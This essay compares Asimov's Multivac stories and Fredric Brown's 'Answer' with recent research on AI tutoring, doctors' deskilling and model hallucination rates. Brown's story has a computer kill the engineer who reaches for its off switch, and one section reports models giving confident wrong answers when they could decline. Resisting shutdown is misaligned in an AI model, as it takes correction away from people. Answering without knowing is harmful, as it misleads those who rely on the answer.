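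The slip is almost certainly Asimov's own, but it suits the story. MQ-17J carries a link to the greatest computer in the Galaxy in his pocket, yet he does the sum in his head, a little like a congressman who has left his pocket computer switched off. His mistake also makes him understate the problem. He wants to alarm the Galactic Council with a pessimistic report, and the true figures would have been more alarming.

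### The answer nobody hears

When people ask whether entropy can be reversed, each machine replies that there is insufficient data for a meaningful answer. From the Universal AC onward, the reply includes the words "as yet". No machine calls reversal impossible, but people tend to take the reply as a no, as when Lupov whispers "No bet" and VJ-23X says "See!"

Jerrodd's small daughters are crying because the stars will go out, so he lies to them about his Microvac's answer. He tells them the machine has promised to take care of everything when the time comes. He destroys the printed strip, but the promise he invented eventually comes true.

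At the end, people's minds fuse with AC one by one. Each loses its identity in a way that Asimov calls "somehow not a loss but a gain". After the last mind has fused, AC goes through every possible relationship among its data and discovers how to reverse entropy, though Asimov doesn't explain the method. No one is left to tell, so AC demonstrates the answer. It says "LET THERE BE LIGHT!", as God does in Genesis, and there is light.

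Some of this reads like human fulfilment. The fusion seems voluntary, and AC is still working on a question that a tipsy technician asked it. Cooperman emphasizes this debt to people. She begins with a reading based on the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, in which Multivac stands for an ideology that people sink into as their bodies waste away. But she thinks this reading can't account for the ending. It implies that the machine would simply be in control, whereas the machine creates a world because people kept asking. In the end, she wants to keep both readings.

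Her darker reading goes too far in blaming Multivac's use of resources for the death of all material life, because the stars would have died anyway. The Cosmic AC helps people stretch out the remaining energy, and an earlier machine moved people's bodies to a new world in time when the original sun failed.

The case for replacement is stronger, because Asimov writes that "there was now no man to whom AC might give the answer". If people had survived inside AC in any ordinary sense, they would have known the answer as soon as AC did. The critic Aaron Jaffe (2019) builds his interpretation on this point in *There Is Yet Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*. He sees Multivac as a knowledge engine that predicts like an oracle, and he argues that the story takes it to an extreme where the author knows everything and no readers are left. He finds a nonhuman kind of happiness in that.

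Adell's bet helps in weighing the two readings, replacement and fulfilment, because Asimov words the question twice. Adell first asks whether *mankind* will one day be able to restore the sun. The second version, which Asimov presents as a simpler wording, asks how anyone could decrease the entropy of the universe and does not mention mankind. AC answers the second question. Whether Adell wins his five dollars on the first depends on whether AC counts as mankind, and the fusion makes that hard to rule out. On balance the events favor replacement, while the tone, with its "gain" and its biblical light, favors fulfilment, and Asimov seems to have been quite content for the machine to inherit from mankind.

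### A switch to turn it off

Fredric Brown told a much harsher version two years earlier in *Answer* (1954), a story of about a page. After engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets, one engineer, Dwar Reyn, asks the machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Chace's *favourite relevant sf short story* reprints most of the text, including its mention of the trillions of people watching.

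The editor Jim Baen wrote in an afterword to Brown's *Answer* that he first took it for the same story as "The Last Question", then decided that the two had only the plot in common. They differ mostly in how the machine comes to power. Brown's computer seizes it within seconds, against resistance, while Asimov's people hand over one task after another so gradually that at no point would anyone think of switching the machine off. "All the Troubles of the World" reverses Brown's ending, with the machine sending a boy to pull the lever and the humans rushing to stop him.

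Asimov finally let someone turn the computer off in *The Life and Times of Multivac*, which the *New York Times Magazine* published in January 1975. In his introduction he proposed moving the quarrel of man versus machine from the present, where emotions and side issues obscure it, to a time centuries ahead, where it would be "stark and simple". In the story, catastrophes have killed nearly everyone. Computers saved the rest, then merged into one Multivac, which now looks after five million people with the help of millions of robots.

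Ronald Bakst, a former member of a small resistance group, defends this comfortable life. His partner, Noreen, does not want the old world back either, but she thinks people no longer need Multivac's help and that more of it "will soften us to death". She says they could run the farms, mines and factories themselves. When Bakst asks how well, she answers "well enough", and better with practice.

Multivac lets people say whatever they like, because it considers talk unimportant, and prevents or punishes only acts. Bakst has studied its network as a mathematical game for more than ten years, looking for a proof that any such network, however well designed, must contain at least one point whose failure will bring down the rest. To get near that point he needs Multivac's trust, so he testifies against a friend who attacked one of its outlets. He then brings it a problem about combinations of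 human genes, which Multivac says is hopelessly large unless someone finds a shortcut. He tempts it with the prospect of breeding a more contented humanity that would accept Multivac without question. While the machine is busy with this, he walks up to it and pulls a joint apart.

Unlike the technicians and officials of the earlier stories, Bakst knows how the machine works, which is why he can stop it. He also deceives the computer, the reverse of what Othman feared. This time the damage is permanent, because Multivac has burned out and Bakst says no one can rebuild it.

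He announces to the fourteen members of the resistance, who are watching by video, that he has given people their freedom. None of them answers. In the last line, he asks, "Isn't that what you want?" They may be shocked, or they may have begun to think about the farms. The story ends before anyone has to run one, so readers never learn whether people would improve with practice, as Noreen is confident they would.

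## How the stories compare with Asimov's own views and with studies of people

A story can contain a claim about people that is clear enough to test, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. Congressman Brant, for example, learns to multiply in a week only because Asimov wrote it that way. Asimov's statements outside his fiction at least show what he believed, and researchers have since tested and observed real people.

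Most of that research is recent. Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers on the causal effects of AI in education in its November edition, up from 20 in its March edition. This research concerns learning and skill, so it is relevant to "Profession" and "The Feeling of Power" but hardly at all to a world governed by Multivac.

### Asimov on computers as teachers

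In October 1988, thirty-one years after "Profession" appeared, the television journalist Bill Moyers asked Asimov whether ordinary people could come to share his passion for learning. In *Isaac Asimov on His Hopes for the Future (Part Two)*, Asimov answered that they would have to, because computers were taking over work that makes little use of the brain and would leave only the more creative kinds. He wanted every home to have a computer outlet connected to enormous libraries, where people could ask about anything that interested them and follow it up at their own speed.

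Asimov compared learning by computer to private tutoring. Rich families once hired a tutor who could adapt lessons to the child. Mass schooling replaced the tutor with one teacher for many children and a fixed curriculum. Asimov said the computer would give everyone their own teacher "in addition to school", which he did not want to abolish. Moyers doubted that a country with such a miserable record of providing classrooms for poor children would provide them with good computers. Asimov conceded that it might not at first, but he expected computers to spread as telephones and clean water had.

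Asimov's home computer works differently from the tapes in "Profession", though his account of it sounds like the opposite of that story. A tape teaches a whole trade that officials have chosen while the person sits still, whereas the home computer does nothing until someone asks it a question. It is closer to the public booths in "All the Troubles of the World", but it keeps no file on the person asking. Asimov's complaint about ordinary schooling also fits Trevelyan, the metallurgist who would not open a manual. People look forward to finishing their education, Asimov said, and "you make them ashamed, afterwards, of going back to learning."

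The story and the interview differ on how common originality is. George Platen ends by accepting that perhaps one person in a million has it. In 1988 Asimov thought that "almost all of us" could probably be creative if education aimed at it from the start. He pointed out that people once thought reading was a rare gift too, until mass schooling showed that it wasn't. George believes the same theory at first but gives it up. Moyers didn't ask about the story, so it isn't clear whether Asimov had changed his mind or had never agreed with the ending he wrote.

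Asimov worried about people losing abilities, but he blamed dull jobs. He said of a man whose work had underused his brain for decades, "You have beaten the creativity out of him." He did not consider whether a computer that answers every question might have a similar effect. His main example of self-directed learning was himself. He had never taken a course in astronomy, yet he had written more books on it than on any other science. His total was 391 books, so his experience is weak evidence of how other people would use the machine.

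### Schoolwork with AI help and without it

The experiment closest to "The Feeling of Power" took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared three ways of practicing mathematics, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms took part, according to the news site PsyPost, over four sessions of ninety minutes each. One group practiced with ChatGPT. Another used a version that gave hints but held back the answer, and the rest worked alone. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED, a public broadcaster, gives these results in comparison with the students who worked alone:

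| Help during practice | Practice problems solved correctly | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | No difference |

Practice scores did not reliably show how much students had learned. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those who worked alone, but learned no more. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Students with AI help were also too optimistic about how much they could learn, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine.

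The trial covered one school, a few topics and a chatbot that is now three years old. It also differs slightly from Asimov's story, because the students failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had. A society would presumably forget arithmetic in the same way, with each generation learning a little less of it than the last, but a trial of four sessions can't show whether that would happen.

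A longer study by researchers in Stockholm and Hong Kong had similar results. They followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, according to the newsletter aiX Weekly (2026). Students who started using AI scored 18 percent higher on homework and finished it about 30 percent faster, but within six months their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. The researchers attribute roughly four-fifths of the decline to students who had the AI do their homework for them. The researchers did not randomly assign students to use AI, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

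### Why one AI tutor helped and another did not

Two randomized trials from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In Sierra Leone, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested a tutoring feature of the company's AI model with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used it in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classrooms. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A gain of this size moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.)

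Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more. If the trend in Google's figures holds for the weakest students, a student who began about 1.3 standard deviations below average gained nothing.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. They gave a randomly chosen half of the instructors an AI study assistant to add to their courses. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant than in other sections of the same course, a difference that would move a median student down to about the 36th percentile.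 Recorded participation in online coursework was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

How people used the two tools may explain much of the difference. In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced each lesson, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Sixty-nine percent of the students completed the intended twelve hours. Only 5 percent of conversations focused on getting direct answers, and Gemini supplied a direct solution in about 2 percent of its messages. The Maryland assistant was optional, and by default it answered questions outright. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guides students toward an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues found that about 74 percent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work.

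It is hard to blame the Maryland assistant because few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those did so for a single session. If it harmed only the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by about two and a half standard deviations, from the middle of the class to the very bottom, which is not believable.

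Either the assistant affected students who never used it, perhaps by changing how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance. With only fifteen instructors in each group, a few strict graders could move the average. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study."

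The two trials also differ in country, subject and students' ages, so comparing them can't prove that how students use AI is what made the difference. A field experiment by the economist Sebastian Gallegos is better evidence because it varied how students used the AI. University students who received guidance on how to learn with a course assistant, rather than just get answers from it, scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final exam. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, with AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes.

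More restrictions are not always better. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students unrestricted use of an AI tutor and made others read on their own first. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall, and students with unrestricted use did better than those who had to wait.

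Asimov's hope of a private teacher for everyone has some support. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from the two kinds of tutoring. His prediction that everyone would then enjoy learning has less support. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a two-year study of an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website, found gains similar to those from the website alone. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the median student wrote to it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Asimov might have answered that these children were doing assigned mathematics, whereas he meant subjects people choose for themselves.

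### Doctors who work without the machine

Students are still acquiring their skills. To see whether people lose skills they already have, researchers have studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen can raise this rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports a randomized trial in which the rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

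*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines how experienced doctors at several Polish centers performed without the AI after it had become part of their routine. Working unaided, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterward. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point fall.

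The study compared two periods, and other things besides the arrival of AI may have changed between them. Doctors may have been busier in the second period, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for factors they had not recorded. A firmer test would compare these doctors with similar ones who never received the AI, over the same months. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further study.

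A later Norwegian study was more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after its removal. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before AI and after its removal were practically the same. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent.

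The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep some of the improvement, but they found no sign of that either. Their results seem precise enough to rule out a lasting decline as steep as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different things.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Skill might decline while doctors use AI and return once they stop. That would fit "The Feeling of Power", where people recover arithmetic within weeks of trying, better than it fits the fear that skills disappear for good.

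The Norwegian study also compares periods without a separate control group, which weakens it. For the less experienced doctors, about seventeen months passed between the first and last phases. They should have improved with practice in that time, which could mask a small loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase, one only fourteen. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection held steady, but improvement over time could have masked a loss there too. An editorial on that study is nevertheless titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

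### A pill instead of study

"Profession" prompted one study. In *Magic Learning Pill*, Matusov and colleagues (2017) interviewed 58 people in the United States, Russia and Brazil and asked whether they would take a pill that gave them knowledge or a skill without the work of learning it. Fifty-seven said they would for at least some of their learning.

"At least some" is a broad category, since it would include someone who wanted the pill only for the tax code. Most of those interviewed also named things they would rather learn the slow way because they valued the learning itself, a choice nobody in the story has.

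The answers show that the bargain in "Profession" appeals to people, which makes Asimov's premise easier to believe. But answers about an imaginary pill are weak evidence of whether people would take a real one, and no evidence of how it would affect them. Fifty-eight interviews are also too few to represent three countries. The reviewer at Classics of Science Fiction doubted that Trevelyan would refuse to study, and the interviews don't settle this, because Matusov and colleagues didn't ask whether people would refuse to study if there were no shortcut.

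### Models that guess

In 2026 some readers of "The Last Question" compared Multivac's "insufficient data" with today's AI models, which often answer when they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right, got five wrong and declined five would have a rate of 50 percent, although it got only 5 percent of all the questions wrong.

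The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent. The readers' contrast therefore holds for some leading models but not others, and a model can evidently be capable without tending to guess.

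The comparison with Multivac is also loose because Artificial Analysis asks questions with known answers, so it can tell when a model has guessed wrong. Adell asked a question that nobody could answer. If Multivac had made something up, he and Lupov would have had no way of knowing, and they would probably have used its answer to settle their bet.
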